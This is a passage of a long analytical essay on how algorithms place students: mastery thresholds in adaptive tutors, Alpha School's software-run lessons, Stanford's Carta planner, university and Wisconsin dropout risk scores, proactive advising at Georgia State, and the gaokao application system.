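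Supporters of compulsory placement can accept all this and still object that the 80 are likely to be students whose parents went to college, and who know that they can dispute a placement and how to do it. The remaining errors then fall mostly on students who would never think of objecting. Dallas's old opt-in system had this defect, as does any system that relies on people to claim their rights. A right to refuse can also harm the student who uses it. The New York maths test underrated women, and a woman who believed her score might have turned down a college-level course that the formula had rightly given her. A student's placement can also affect classmates. When Chicago required every ninth-grader to take algebra in 1997, the grades and test scores of stronger pupils fell, perhaps because teachers had to slow down. An institution responsible for the whole class therefore has some reason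 to decide who joins it.

On the other side, the New York follow-up shows that the more accurate of two systems can still harm the students it holds back. Nobody knew this when the colleges adopted the formula, and researchers took years to establish it. In the meantime, a right to refuse would have protected at least some of those students, even before anyone understood the problem. Students also know things that no formula includes, such as that they had a fever on the day of the test or have spent ten years doing a builder's accounts.

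Even if the formula accounted for all of this, the right cut point would still differ from one student to the next, because it depends on how bad it would be for that student to fail and how bad it would be to lose a term. A student who would lose a scholarship over one bad grade has good reason to be cautious. A mother of two who has saved enough for exactly four terms has good reason to take the risk. If both have a forecast of 0.62, a compulsory cut point of 0.65 treats them identically and is wrong for at least one of them. Better data about who passes will not help, because the two students differ in what they stand to lose, not in their ability. Pettit would add that compulsory placement puts students under another's power even when the forecasts are accurate.

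For adults who pay for their own courses, the second case seems better. The point about unequal use is serious, but it is mainly a reason to choose the default carefully, so that people who never object still get a good placement. It does not justify making people who do object accept a bad one. A college can also usually avoid this choice by setting the default with its most accurate formula and still letting students refuse. If places in the college-level course are short, it can say so openly instead of describing the shortage as a judgement about readiness.

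Children are a harder case, since the person who refuses is usually a parent. The Dallas default of honours maths keeps the route to calculus open for longer, and it takes away no option the child had before, because a family that declines gets the ordinary class. A rule that put children in the lower class by default would need much more justification, even if families had the same right to decline.

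Dallas's right to decline also does nothing for a pupil who just misses the cut-off, because she needs a way to ask for the harder class. Some pupils evidently found one. Among those who seem to have started outside honours maths, about 20 per cent of white and 18 per cent of Hispanic pupils still reached Algebra I before high school, compared with 9 per cent of Black pupils. These figures are approximate because Vargas Castaño and colleagues had to infer who was in honours classes. If colleges let students refuse remedial placements, the same inequality could easily appear there. To limit it, a college would have to tell every student, along with her placement, that she can refuse it, what her forecast and the cut point were, and how students like her have fared on each route.

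## AI tutors that decide what a pupil studies next

An adaptive tutor is software that picks each exercise based on a pupil's earlier answers. A college places a student in maths once, and the student knows about it. The tutor makes a much smaller placement every few minutes, when it gives a pupil another problem on adding fractions or moves her on to multiplying them. Parents are unlikely to appeal against one extra fractions problem, but over several years thousands of these decisions can determine whether she reaches algebra by thirteen, as Dallas wanted its stronger pupils to do.

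A tutor typically uses a map of skills and their prerequisites to choose the next task. It keeps an estimate of how well the pupil knows each skill, and offers tasks on a skill she hasn't passed but whose prerequisites she has passed. Some tutors also bring back an old skill when they predict she is about to forget it. Her progress then depends mostly on the estimate and on how high it must rise before she may move on.

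### Estimating what a pupil knows

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, from Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and keeps a running probability, *p*, that she does. A right answer raises *p*, but not all the way to 1, because she may have guessed. A wrong answer lowers it, but not to 0, because she may have slipped. Let *g* be the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill guesses correctly, and *s* the chance that a pupil who knows it slips. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

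after a right answer: *p* × (1 − *s*) / [*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *g*]

after a wrong answer: *p* × *s* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*)]

Pupils also learn from practice, so the tutor raises *p*, its estimate of the chance that the pupil knows the skill. If *t* is the chance that a pupil who didn't know the skill learns it from the task, the tutor replaces *p* with *p* + (1 − *p*) × *t*. Once *p* reaches the mastery threshold, often 0.95, the pupil moves on.

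In this example, a tutor uses a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95 for two invented pupils, Maya and Tom. It starts with a probability of 0.4 that Maya knows the skill and 0.1 that Tom does. When Maya gets the first question right, her probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75, and the learning step takes it to 0.775.

| Right answers in a row | Maya | Tom |
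|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.989 (passes) | 0.945 |
| 4 | | 0.989 (passes) |

Tom's first right answer brings him exactly to Maya's starting point, so he needs four right answers to pass, one more than she does. Each is half a percentage point below the threshold one question before passing, so a threshold of 0.94 would have let both pass one question earlier.

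If Maya gets the second question wrong, her probability falls from 0.775 to 0.301, and the learning step raises it only to 0.371, slightly below where she started. She then needs three more right answers, for a total of five questions.

In the most common version of the method, the tutor starts with the same estimate of how likely each pupil is to know a skill, so Maya and Tom would start level. Their starting estimates differ only if the tutor sets them individually, for example from a diagnostic test or from work on earlier skills. The extra question is a sensible precaution if Tom is less likely to know the skill, but if he knows it as well as Maya does, he is doing extra work because of his record.

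### When pacing becomes tracking

One extra question takes a minute or two. But if every skill goes as in the table and both pupils spend the same time at their screens, Maya finishes four skills for every three of Tom's. If she passes 400 in a year, he passes 300, and after three years at that rate he is 300 skills behind her, a full year's work at his pace. Real pupils make mistakes and catch up in places, so the gap would not grow this evenly. It could also grow faster if the tutor uses Tom's slow progress on one skill to set a low starting point for the next.

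If Tom's school lets pupils start algebra only after they finish a certain unit, his pace has the same effect as tracking, even though nobody has put him in a lower class. There was no faculty meeting about a cut point, as there was in New York, and no letter went home. His situation is close to what Ullmann-Margalit called drifting, except that software picked most of the steps.

Defenders of mastery learning, the principle that pupils should master one skill before starting the next, reasonably reply that an ordinary class moves on according to the timetable, so a pupil who never understood fractions carries that gap into algebra. *Mastery-Based Learning*, from 2 Hour Learning, the company that sells Alpha School's teaching model to other private schools, argues that most schools fix the time and let mastery vary. In a randomised experiment on the tutoring system ALEKS, a stricter mastery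 rule modestly improved how much students retained, though the effect varied between students and subjects. A slow pace is therefore not unjust in itself. Tom has a complaint if the extra practice teaches him nothing, or if no adult ever checks how far the gap has grown.

The case for the 0.95 threshold is weaker than its long use suggests. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) traces the threshold to Bayesian knowledge tracing, where it is the probability that a pupil knows a skill. Newer tutors often use neural networks that instead predict whether the pupil's next answer will be right. With Maya's slip rate, a pupil who certainly knows the skill gets only 90 per cent of questions right. An accurate prediction would therefore never go above 0.9, and a threshold of 0.95 would keep her on the same skill for ever.

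Meng and colleagues applied twelve thresholds to records from four sets of students, using six models. With a threshold of 0.80 on American middle-school maths, Bayesian knowledge tracing would have moved the pupil on in 89 per cent of cases, where each case is one pupil working on one skill. A neural network with the same threshold would have done so in 11 per cent, although it predicted pupils' answers better. A school that upgraded its tutor to a more accurate model but kept the same threshold could therefore hold back most of its pupils by accident.

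The researchers found that, in some settings, pupils with the strongest earlier records moved on up to 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Because they worked from old records, this doesn't show that a threshold harmed anyone. Raising the threshold did not reliably narrow the gap in how well the two groups did afterwards. Where the gap did narrow, this was partly because fewer of the weaker pupils moved on and were counted.

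To find the best threshold, Meng and colleagues had to decide how much weight to give extra practice, later success and the number of pupils who advance. In nine of the thirty combinations of weights they tried, both kinds of model did best with a threshold of 0.50, the lowest option. Setting a mastery threshold, like setting the New York cut points, therefore involves judging which mistake is worse, and a school that buys a tutor may never learn that someone made this judgement.

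A tutor can also move pupils on before they have learned a skill. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) simulated slow learners, who had a 5 per cent chance of picking up a skill from each task, working with a tutor tuned to fast learners. They learned 95 per cent of the skills only when the mastery threshold was raised to 0.998, and they then practised far more than they would have with a tutor tuned to them. The same setting can waste one pupil's time and leave another with gaps, even though the tutor tells both that they have "mastered" the skill.

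### Alpha School's two-hour day

Alpha School, a network of 46 American private schools that charge up to $75,000 a year, has gone further than most in handing lessons to software. Pupils spend about two hours each morning on academic subjects and the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking and running a business. The adults, called "guides", motivate the children but do not plan lessons or mark work. In *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, one satisfied mother says the school wants "zero teaching" of academic subjects from its staff, though Alpha says that pupils do have access to reading specialists and some others.

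The software, TimeBack, sets the day's work. Each pupil gets two hours of activities at her current level, across various educational apps (Piper, 2026, *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*). Austin Scholar, a former Alpha pupil, explains in the newsletter *The Alpha App Stack* that the software breaks the year's goals into weekly and daily ones. A pupil should earn 120 points a day, one for each minute of productive work.

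New modules open once a pupil consistently gets 90 per cent of answers right. This threshold is strict enough that a pupil who knows a skill perfectly but slips on one question in ten, on average, would miss it on a ten-question test about a quarter of the time.

Alpha School describes a "waste meter" that uses computer vision to detect when a pupil is off task, for instance scrolling without reading, and shows her how many minutes she is "burning". In Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Alpha's chief learning scientist, Carl Hendrick, says the system collects hundreds of data points, such as whether a pupil paused on a question or guessed her way through five, and combines them over weeks and months.

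Pupils also earn "Alpha Bucks", which they can invest or spend on their own projects and on privileges such as a bean-bag seat. A perfect score on a standardised test earns a pupil $100, and when a whole year group meets its weekly goals, it may get a trip to a petting zoo. Finishing the morning's work also gives pupils access to the afternoon's activities.

None of this is hidden from the pupils, so it isn't manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, but it is less clear that it works through reasons. Callard's music student works for the sake of the music, whereas a child who does fractions to earn a bean bag has learned a reason unrelated to fractions. The reward may still keep her working long enough to find a better reason, as gold stars sometimes do. The meter is harder to defend. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research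 suggesting that learners who feel constantly watched may avoid experimenting and making mistakes, both of which they need to do. Alpha replies that nobody is punished over the meter, and that children who see they are wasting half their time ask for coaching.

### What Alpha claims and what reporters found

Alpha's main claim is that its pupils learn twice as fast as their peers. It measures this with MAP Growth, a test that many American schools use. Piper explains that a typical third-grader in the middle of the national range gains about 7 points in reading between autumn and winter, so Alpha counts a gain of 14 as "2x". The method is unreliable for older pupils, who gain very little on this test. A strong ninth-grade reader is expected to gain 0.23 points in a year. If she gains 2, which is within normal chance variation, Alpha's method counts this as "9x" growth, and averaging her with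 a classmate who grew at the normal rate gives "5x" for the pair. Piper thinks that Alpha's pupils probably do gain something, at least where the school suits them, but are not learning twice as much.

Even by this measure, most pupils fall short. According to internal figures obtained by the *New York Times* and reported in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026), 42 per cent of pupils met the 2x goal in both maths and reading. About half of pupils up to eighth grade missed it in maths. Only 37 per cent of pupils who started the year at or below the national median in maths had met it by winter.

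The last figure is relevant to tracking. *Mastery-Based Learning* promises "No tracking, no labels", and Alpha may well use no labels. But if pupils who start behind are less likely to reach the faster pace, they will fall further behind their schoolmates while everyone works at "their own level". The figure doesn't prove that this happens, because a child may miss a doubled target and still learn faster than she would have elsewhere.

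Results from publicly funded schools are worse. The Texas Tribune (2026), in an investigation with ProPublica, found that Alpha's leaders had predicted that 65 per cent of pupils at an online charter school in Arizona would be proficient in English after its first year, and 60 per cent in maths. In preliminary state results, the shares were 28 and 10 per cent. At a struggling charter school in Austin that used the software, the share of pupils who passed state tests rose from 19 to 21 per cent, while the share working at grade level fell from 10 per cent to zero. Neither school is a fair test of Alpha's private campuses, because the Austin school already faced closure and pupils who move to an online school may already have been struggling. Still, both schools are more like the places where Alpha now wants to expand than a $75,000 school is. According to Arshad, more than 2,600 public school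 pupils in Texas and South Carolina use Alpha's platform.

Serfaty and colleagues saw documents from 2023–24 in which about half a dozen families at the Brownsville campus in Texas raised concerns about the teaching and their children's anxiety. Some parents described children working late into the night to improve their daily numbers. Jessica Lopez, who withdrew two daughters, said that they had met their targets but lost their curiosity, and that they were behind when they entered public school. Another Brownsville mother said that her youngest child's reading took off within weeks and that the girl did extra work at home because she enjoyed it. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* drew on leaked documents in which the company found that faulty AI-generated lesson plans sometimes did "more harm than good".

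Alpha disputes nearly all of this. It denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the early Brownsville school used a "confusing and ineffective" hybrid of home and school that was nothing like what it does now, and that the families who left did so because the school no longer matched their preferences. In a statement to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), it called the claims about its technology and its handling of pupils' privacy inaccurate and misleading. *Wired* had published similar accounts from families, and Alpha told The Texas Tribune that it had given the magazine documents contradicting its central claims. It did not share these with the Tribune because some of the strongest evidence was in children's private records.

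That is a legitimate reason to withhold a child's file, but it doesn't explain why Alpha has not released anonymous test data. Without that data, outsiders can't tell how much of the pupils' results is due to the software and how much to their wealthy, ambitious families, or how common the experiences of half a dozen unhappy families are. The Brownsville accounts do illustrate the danger that a child will meet the software's target every day while her parents and guides mistake the numbers for proof that all is well.

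### Test scores and later choices

Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* cites better evidence on AI tutors, a 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils. The review found generally positive effects from AI-driven tutoring systems, but the advantage almost vanished when researchers compared these systems with simpler software that also made pupils work actively.

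Three randomised trials from 2026 found different effects. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the practice site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone, and pupils seldom used the tutor. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

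The differences are understandable, since teachers brought some tutors into lessons, while students could open or ignore others. The main results of all three trials cover scores, grades and use, not which courses students chose afterwards or what they hoped to become, and eight weeks would be too short to show either.

Test scores are a poor measure of how a tutor affects pupils' plans. In Wake County, pupils' plans became more ambitious while their grades stayed mediocre. With a tutor, the opposite could happen. A girl might gain 0.26 standard deviations in maths but conclude from two years of timed exercises that the subject is not for her. Or a boy might have his first success in maths with the tutor and choose physics because of it. To find out, researchers would have to ask pupils about their plans before and after using the tutor, track their course choices over the next few years,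 and ideally assign different mastery thresholds at random. The Sierra Leone result makes random assignment of thresholds more pressing, because a tutor that helps stronger pupils most will also widen the gaps within a class.

### Material chosen by description

Bayesian knowledge tracing uses only a pupil's answers. A language model tutor may also have information about who she is, from her profile or from what she writes. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested whether such information changes the explanations that models give. They had nine models choose and write explanations for students described by traits such as race, sex, income and disability, using more than 17,000 explanations at several levels of difficulty.

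The models treated the students differently, with income making the most difference on average and race and sex the least. Some differences followed familiar stereotypes and others reversed them, so pushing every disadvantaged group towards harder material would not work as a correction.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The test gave them little to go on except the description, whereas a real tutor soon has a pupil's answers as well. The test is therefore most relevant to the first few sessions, when a low starting estimate does the most to set a pupil's pace. A school could run a similar check by giving its tutor two pupils with identical answers but different backgrounds and comparing the next twenty tasks it assigns to each.

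### Letting pupils dispute the estimate

Some researchers have long built tutors with an "open learner model", which shows the pupil the system's estimate of what she knows. In some versions she can also challenge or negotiate the estimate. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), an essay on the field of AI in education, proposes extending this to assignments, so that a pupil could ask why she was given one and help shape it.

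With Tom's numbers, a challenge could be quick. He says he already knows the skill, and the tutor immediately gives him three questions. If he does know it, he has a 73 per cent chance of answering all three correctly (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If he can only guess, the chance is under 1 per cent. A school that let pupils skip ahead after three right answers would therefore rarely advance one who was guessing, but it would also hold back about a quarter of those who knew the skill.

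Pupils may not use this limited challenge well. The same essay cites a study of a learning game in which students with moderate control learned more than those with either none or a great deal. The study supports such challenges only indirectly, because it concerned control over activities rather than disputes about an estimate. The essay also distinguishes having choices from being able to make good ones. A pupil who doesn't understand fractions may struggle to see that she doesn't, and one who wants to finish early has a motive to claim that she understands them. Confident pupils may also be the most likely to challenge an estimate, as with refusing a placement. The tutor could reduce that problem by offering the three questions to everyone at the start of a skill.

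Alpha's pupils can already see their progress rings, goals and wasted minutes. But neither Alpha School's account of its system nor *Mastery-Based Learning* describes a way for a pupil to tell the software that she was thinking when the camera marked her as idle.

An open learner model also wouldn't resolve a complaint about the threshold. After three right answers, Tom might accept that 0.945 is a fair estimate but object that a threshold of 0.95 is too high. The school or the company that sells the tutor sets the threshold, so he would need a teacher with the authority to overrule it.

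## Course recommendations and risk scores for students

Tom's tutor chose his next exercise for him. University students mostly choose their own courses, so software influences them less directly. A course planner shows a student information about courses and may recommend some. A risk score estimates how likely she is to fail or drop out, and it usually goes to an adviser, who may then contact her. Unlike a planner, a risk score may be used without the student ever knowing it exists.

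### Carta and the effect of past grades

Carta is a planning website that researchers at Stanford University built for its undergraduates. For each course, it shows the grades past students received, the hours a week they said they spent on it, and their reviews. Students don't have to use it, but more than 80 per cent do each term. Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues ran two experiments to measure Carta's effect on students' grades, described in *How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students' GPA* (2018).

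The first study took place in autumn 2016, when Carta was new. The researchers thought it would be wrong to force students to use the site or to keep them off it, so they encouraged a random half of 6,516 students to use it, through an email from the registrar and a link in their enrolment to-do list. Of the encouraged students, 80 per cent used Carta, compared with 52 per cent of the others.

The encouraged students' grades that term were 0.05 standard deviations lower on average. That average includes many students whom the email did not affect, because they would have used Carta anyway or would not have used it either way. For students who used Carta because of the encouragement, the researchers estimate a fall of 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 39th percentile. Dividing 0.05 by the 28-percentage-point difference in use gives a smaller fall, about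 0.18, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Grades fell most among students with below-median grades, and the fall among stronger students was small enough to be due to chance.

The encouraged students seem to have done worse than the other group in the same courses, getting lower grades in 16 of the 20 courses most popular with first-years. The researchers found no sign that Carta led students to harder courses. They compared the two groups' choices on eight measures, including the number of As usually given, the workload and the number of departments, and found no significant differences.

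In the second experiment, in autumn 2017, the researchers changed only which information 5,989 Carta users saw without clicking. When students reached a course page, the panel with past grades was open for some and closed for others, and the workload panel varied in the same way. An open grade panel lowered students' grades by 0.05 standard deviations, while an open workload panel had no clear effect. Students who started with both panels closed still opened the grade panel about half the time, so a default that took one click to undo was enough to change grades. But students who saw both panels open did not get significantly lower grades than those who saw both closed, which suggests that the effect depends on what else is on the page.

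Bocar Wade, an undergraduate, offered a likely explanation for the lower grades in The Stanford Daily's *CARTA use leads to lower grades, Stanford report finds*. He had seen that many students in French got As, so he practised less than he thought he should. Chaturapruek and colleagues could not test this because they did not measure effort or confidence. They also point out that slightly lower grades might be acceptable in exchange for less stress at a university where nearly everyone graduates.

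Carta's figures were accurate, and nobody meant to lower anyone's grades. But the choice of which true information to show first affected how well students did, even though giving Nell true information seemed the least objectionable way to influence her. A university therefore can't defend a display just by saying that every number on it is correct. This is a reason to test the display, but not to hide the grades, since students with well-connected friends would hear about them anyway. When Cornell University began publishing median grades in 1998, students did move towards leniently graded courses, so the results at Stanford may not hold elsewhere.

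### Do recommendations widen or narrow choice?

A recommender goes further than a display by suggesting particular courses. A common method is to find past students with similar records and recommend what they took next. If 90 of 100 such students took optics and three took philosophy of science, the system will put optics first. Students who follow the advice then add to optics' lead in the data. The same method could widen a student's choice if its designers gave extra weight to good matches in departments she has never tried.

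There is little field evidence on which of these happens. Carta did not change the number of departments students chose from or the balance between sciences and humanities, but it displayed courses more than it recommended them. The newest large trial, of readiness notices in 110 schools, changed pupils' plans but not the courses they took the next year. *The Effects of An Automatic Notification Tool to Increase Participation* reports that the notices raised the share of pupils planning to take an advanced course by 23 to 24 percentage points in maths and by 8 to 13 in English.

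The notices widened pupils' plans, but they could hardly have narrowed them, because they only told pupils that they could aim higher. A system that learns from past enrolments will also advise some students to aim lower, and neither trial tested the effect of such advice.

### University risk scores that used race

In March 2021, Todd Feathers of The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, reported that large public universities were using race to predict which students would drop out. The universities used Navigate, software from EAB, a company with more than 500 client institutions. When an adviser opened a student's record, Navigate showed whether the student had a high, moderate or low risk of dropping out if she stayed in her major. Its Major Explorer function then showed how her risk might fall if she switched to another.

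According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), the software rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the universities The Markup examined included race in their models, and at several, race was among the most influential factors. Advisers rarely learned how the scores worked. Even administrators at Texas A&M had not known that race was an input.

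EAB replied that its clients disagreed about using demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them. Texas A&M said it would stop showing the scores to advisers and asked EAB for models that don't use race. The University of Houston changed nothing, the University of Massachusetts Amherst seems to have hidden the scores from some staff, and four other universities did not answer. These replies date from 2021. Because EAB tailors its models to each client, a student who wants to know whether race affects her score today has to ask her university.

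The unequal ratings alone do not show that the scores were inaccurate. If Black students at a university drop out more often, an accurate forecast will reflect that. But two students with the same grades and courses could get different labels because of their race, which neither can change.

There is also evidence that such forecasts are less accurate for some groups. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara et al., 2023) found that models that predict college success were less accurate for students from racial minorities, and that the usual technical corrections mostly failed to fix this. For community colleges, Bird et al. trace part of the problem to administrative records, which predict success less well for Black students than for white students. Removing race from the model would not make those records more informative. The model might also infer race from a student's postcode, school and family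 income, as Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department began scoring much younger pupils. Its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, race, family income and details of the school. The department set the cut point at 78.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about three points on either side. DEWS labelled pupils who scored below about 75.5 per cent "high risk", in red, and those above about 81.5 per cent "low risk", in green. Counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first.

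Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked nearly a decade of these forecasts in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). On-time graduation rates were 97 per cent for pupils labelled low risk, 83 per cent for moderate risk and just under 70 per cent for high risk. The system ranked the groups correctly, but most pupils labelled high risk still graduated on time.

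Two Black pupils, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That is roughly right if a red label predicts that a pupil will not graduate on time, but it is unfair to DEWS if the label means only that the pupil's risk is above average. A busy teacher could easily read the label the first way. Townsend and Newton did not know about the scores until a reporter contacted them.

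The scores also ranked some pupils in the wrong order. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, white pupils scored about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would reach the white pupils sooner, although both groups needed help equally. The state had introduced DEWS partly to narrow its racial gap in graduation.

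To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost identical, but the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk ones first. The high-risk pupils were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 11.6 points), so DEWS may have helped them a good deal or not at all. The comparison covers only pupils near the line, so it can't show how the labels affected pupils with much lower scores.

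The department defended DEWS, in remarks quoted by PBS Wisconsin, by saying that it used the past to predict the future so that schools could "change course in the present". Perdomo and colleagues call this a self-negating prophecy, a warning that succeeds by making itself less likely to come true. This requires someone to act on the warning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department did not prescribe how schools should respond to a score and did not systematically record what they did.

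### What the school already revealed

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data DEWS used, plus some public data about school districts, and another only on data about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Each model picked out the 11 per cent of pupils it rated most at risk. In the first model's group, 61 per cent graduated on time, and in the second's, 68 per cent.

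Of every hundred pupils selected, the individual model identified 39 who would not graduate on time, and the school-level model identified 32. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding where to send help. If tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces about five more graduates per hundred pupils, whichever model selected them. School-level data also point to remedies that individual scores do not, such as smaller classes. Five high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

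This argument assumes that help works about equally well for everyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. If it works best for pupils with particular problems, information about individual pupils is more useful. A school-level model also misses struggling pupils in rich districts, and a counsellor with 300 pupils can't use it to decide whom to call first. Still, it doesn't label individual children, and the state could have used it to decide where to spend money without collecting each pupil's suspensions and test scores for that purpose.

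DEWS is no longer in use. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing the scores from 12 October 2023 while it explored other tools. In August 2026, its page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* still carried a notice that the department was evaluating the system's future.

### Predictions that help to cause their outcomes

A warning can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. Suppose 60 of 100 physics students with the same record would finish the degree if nobody intervened, and a risk model correctly gives each a 60 per cent chance. Their advisers see that the students' predicted chance of finishing sociology is higher and persuade 20 to switch. If those 20 were typical of the group, 12 would have finished physics, so only 48 of the original 100 now do.

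When the university updates the model, students with this record get a score of 48 per cent. Their advisers, now more worried, persuade 30 of the next hundred to leave, and only 42 finish. The students are as able as before, but each departure goes into the records as evidence that such students don't finish physics, and each new score matches the data. According to Feathers, EAB trained each university's model on two to ten or more years of its own student outcomes, so past advice could affect later scores in this way.

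Successful help has the opposite effect. If tutoring raises the number who finish from 60 to 70, the next model will rate similar students as lower-risk, and the university may decide that they no longer need tutors. The university can avoid both mistakes only if it records who received which advice or help, and even then it has to estimate what would have happened without it. Unlike the New York colleges' records, which left out students whom the old test had kept out of college-level courses, the university's records include the students it advised, but the advice has changed their results.

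It is unclear how often this happens at real universities. Experts told The Markup that Major Explorer was likely to push Black students out of science and maths, which is weaker evidence than a finding that it did. To test for this effect, a university could hide the scores from a random half of its advisers and compare how many students in each group stayed in science. Some students who switch may be glad they did, so the university would also need to ask them a few years later.

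A human adviser can start the same process without an algorithm. Townsend's counsellor would not recommend her for college-level Advanced Placement classes because her grades had slipped. Nothing suggests that the counsellor used DEWS. Townsend's parents and Newton encouraged her to apply anyway, and she came to enjoy the classes. If she had accepted the advice, nobody would have found out that it was wrong.

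### Georgia State and students who don't ask for help

The best argument for risk scores is that students in trouble often don't ask for help. From 2016, Georgia State University led a randomised trial of proactive advising at 11 public universities, with about 10,000 students who were poor or the first in their families to go to college. Half received an extra adviser, usually responsible for no more than 150 students, who followed up early alerts, reviewed their degree plans and contacted them without waiting to be asked.

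*MAAPS Advising Experiment*, an independent evaluation by Ithaka S+R, reports that 68 per cent of Georgia State students with the extra adviser had graduated after six years, compared with 61 per cent of the others. Among Black students, the figures were 70 and 55 per cent, while other students gained almost nothing. Students with the extra adviser asked for fewer than one contact each on average over four years. More than 20 contacts per student began in other ways, so nearly all contacts would have been missed if advisers had waited for students to ask.

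Across all 11 universities, however, 70 per cent of students in each group graduated. Georgia State was the only one to continue the programme for six years, and several others never managed to offer all of it. Luck may also have played a part. The evaluators counted a result as significant if it had less than a one-in-ten chance of occurring without any effect from the programme, so about one of the 11 universities would pass that test even if the programme did nothing. The gain among Black students at Georgia State is too large to dismiss easily as luck, but it comes from about 400 students at one university that had already reorganised its advising.

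The trial also tested alerts and advisers together. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied the records of the trial's five advisers at Georgia State. They estimate that up to two-thirds of the advisers' actions drew on information missing from the university's data, though their statistical test cannot prove it. The advisers' notes mention one student who could not walk far between classes and another who had no books. The researchers did not have the risk scores, so they could not tell how much the scores contributed. A university that bought the software and cut its advising staff would have little reason to expect Georgia State's results.

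Georgia State does not use race in its alerts, and Ithaka S+R found no evidence that the university's programme pushed Black students out of science. In spring 2020, 16 per cent of Black students in the study were majoring in science or technology, the same share as other students. This is reassuring, but advisers could in principle have persuaded equal shares of both groups to leave these majors.

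The advisers' notes give an example of acceptable steering. When a student on the pre-nursing course struggled with maths, the adviser explained the grades that nursing required, "without being discouraging". The student could check those requirements and then decide whether to get a tutor, retake the course or choose something else. If the adviser had said only that similar students did better in sociology, the student might have worried without being able to tell whether the comparison applied to them.

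It also matters whose interest the advice serves. EAB marketed Navigate partly as a way for universities to avoid the cost of replacing students who drop out. Keeping a student enrolled usually serves her interest too, but not when she would be better off transferring, or when an easier major would keep her enrolled but take her away from the career she wants.

Georgia State's advisers could see the risk scores, but students could not. By most of the standards for autonomy, a student should at least know that a score exists and what it may lead her adviser to do. It is less clear whether she should see the number. Carta's users saw accurate figures about other people's grades, and some seem to have done worse because of them. A student who reads that she has a 48 per cent chance of finishing physics might work harder, or she might give up. Until a university tests this, it could first tell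 her about the problems behind the score that she can act on, such as an unpaid bill or a low mark in calculus, and show her the number if she asks.

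## AI advice on choosing a university: China's applicants and ChatGPT's college planner

Georgia State's advisers contacted students who hadn't asked for help, but in China millions of school-leavers and their parents seek it because they have only a few days to choose a university and a subject. Much of the advice they find now comes from AI. An applicant sees this advice and can ignore it, so she is freer than Rosa was in New York. But she can't easily undo her choice, thousands of others may be acting on the same advice, and she may not be able to tell why one programme is on her list and another isn't.

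### One score and one list

Entry to a Chinese university depends almost entirely on the gaokao, the national exam at the end of school. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for it this year. In late June, each candidate learns her score and her rank in her province. She then has a few days to submit a ranked list of programmes, which in many provinces can have dozens of entries. A computer takes the applicants in order of rank and sends each one's record to the first entry on her list that still has a place. The score of the last person admitted becomes that entry's cut-off, so applicants have to submit their lists before anyone knows this year's cut-offs.

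An applicant who aims too high with every entry gets none of them, and then has to hope for leftover places in a later round, settle for a vocational college, or spend another year preparing for the exam. If she aims too low, she gets a place, but her score could have got her into a more selective programme. A less obvious risk is that an entry is often a group of programmes at one university. If the ones she wanted are full and she has refused to move to another in the group, the university can return her record, and she is out of the round. If she agreed to move, she may spend four years on a subject she didn't choose.

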